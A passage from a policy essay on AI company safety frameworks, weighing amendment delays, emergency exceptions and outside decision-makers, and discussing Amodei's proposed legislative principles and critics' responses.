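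Delaying policy changes makes it harder to correct mistakes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares safety policies to early versions of a product, which companies should try out and improve quickly. He wants critics to pay attention to how often companies revise their policies. The delay could apply only to changes that loosen a policy, but someone would have to decide which changes do. Of the 28 listed Anthropic amendments counted earlier, eight were neutral or mixed.

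An emergency could also call for a looser rule. Suppose a computer worm is disabling hospitals, and Tern's policy forbids using its model in the way that would find the flaw fastest. A policy change that took effect after 60 days would come too late. Tern could have an outsider review urgent changes within 48 hours, with approved changes taking effect immediately and expiring after 14 days. Tern could then still respond quickly, but a company might start to call every competitive setback an emergency.

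A delay on amendments also makes other ways around a policy's requirements more attractive. OpenAI never amended its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it said the existing wording already had the meaning it needed. Only an outside decision-maker could have limited OpenAI's ability to rely on its own reading. That person or body would rule on ambiguous wording, judge whether a model had crossed a threshold and decide whether a competitor clause applied.

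This is the most powerful of the five proposals and the hardest to carry out. The decision-maker would need access to secret information, rare expertise and income that doesn't depend on the company. The default when the decision-maker doesn't answer in time also matters. If releases can go ahead, a small office will let most of them through. If they have to wait, the office will delay harmless releases and possibly urgent repairs. One compromise is to let a company add protections immediately but make it wait for an answer before it removes any.

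### Amodei's proposals for a law

The principles for legislation that Amodei published in November 2026 would put an outside decision-maker into law. They cover companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed account of the five:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
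- A government agency, or an outside body it approves, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
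- Models at certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could block their training or use.

The second and fifth would change the most, because a company could no longer settle the question by interpreting its own policy. The power to extend the wait would also fill a gap in Anthropic's 14-day trial, which has no stated consequence if researchers find a problem. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI regulation. A company that used a lawful exception recklessly could still have to pay for the damage. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas.

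Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. A ban leaves less room for exceptions than a speed limit, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that theirs are not.

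thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they have enough force. He expects that companies could game the risk assessments, and he wants Anthropic to explain how tests and audits would lead to consequences. The power to block a model answers part of this, though "unacceptable" is no more precise than the wording in the companies' own policies.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has the opposite worry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks established companies would shape the rules to keep challengers out. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would spare most small firms, but a challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up. His point about officials is stronger. Amodei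 does ask for clear procedures, but a good bill would also need published reasons, deadlines and appeals to a court. It would probably need an emergency exception too, and Congress would have to decide who could use it, how long it would last and who could refuse to renew it.
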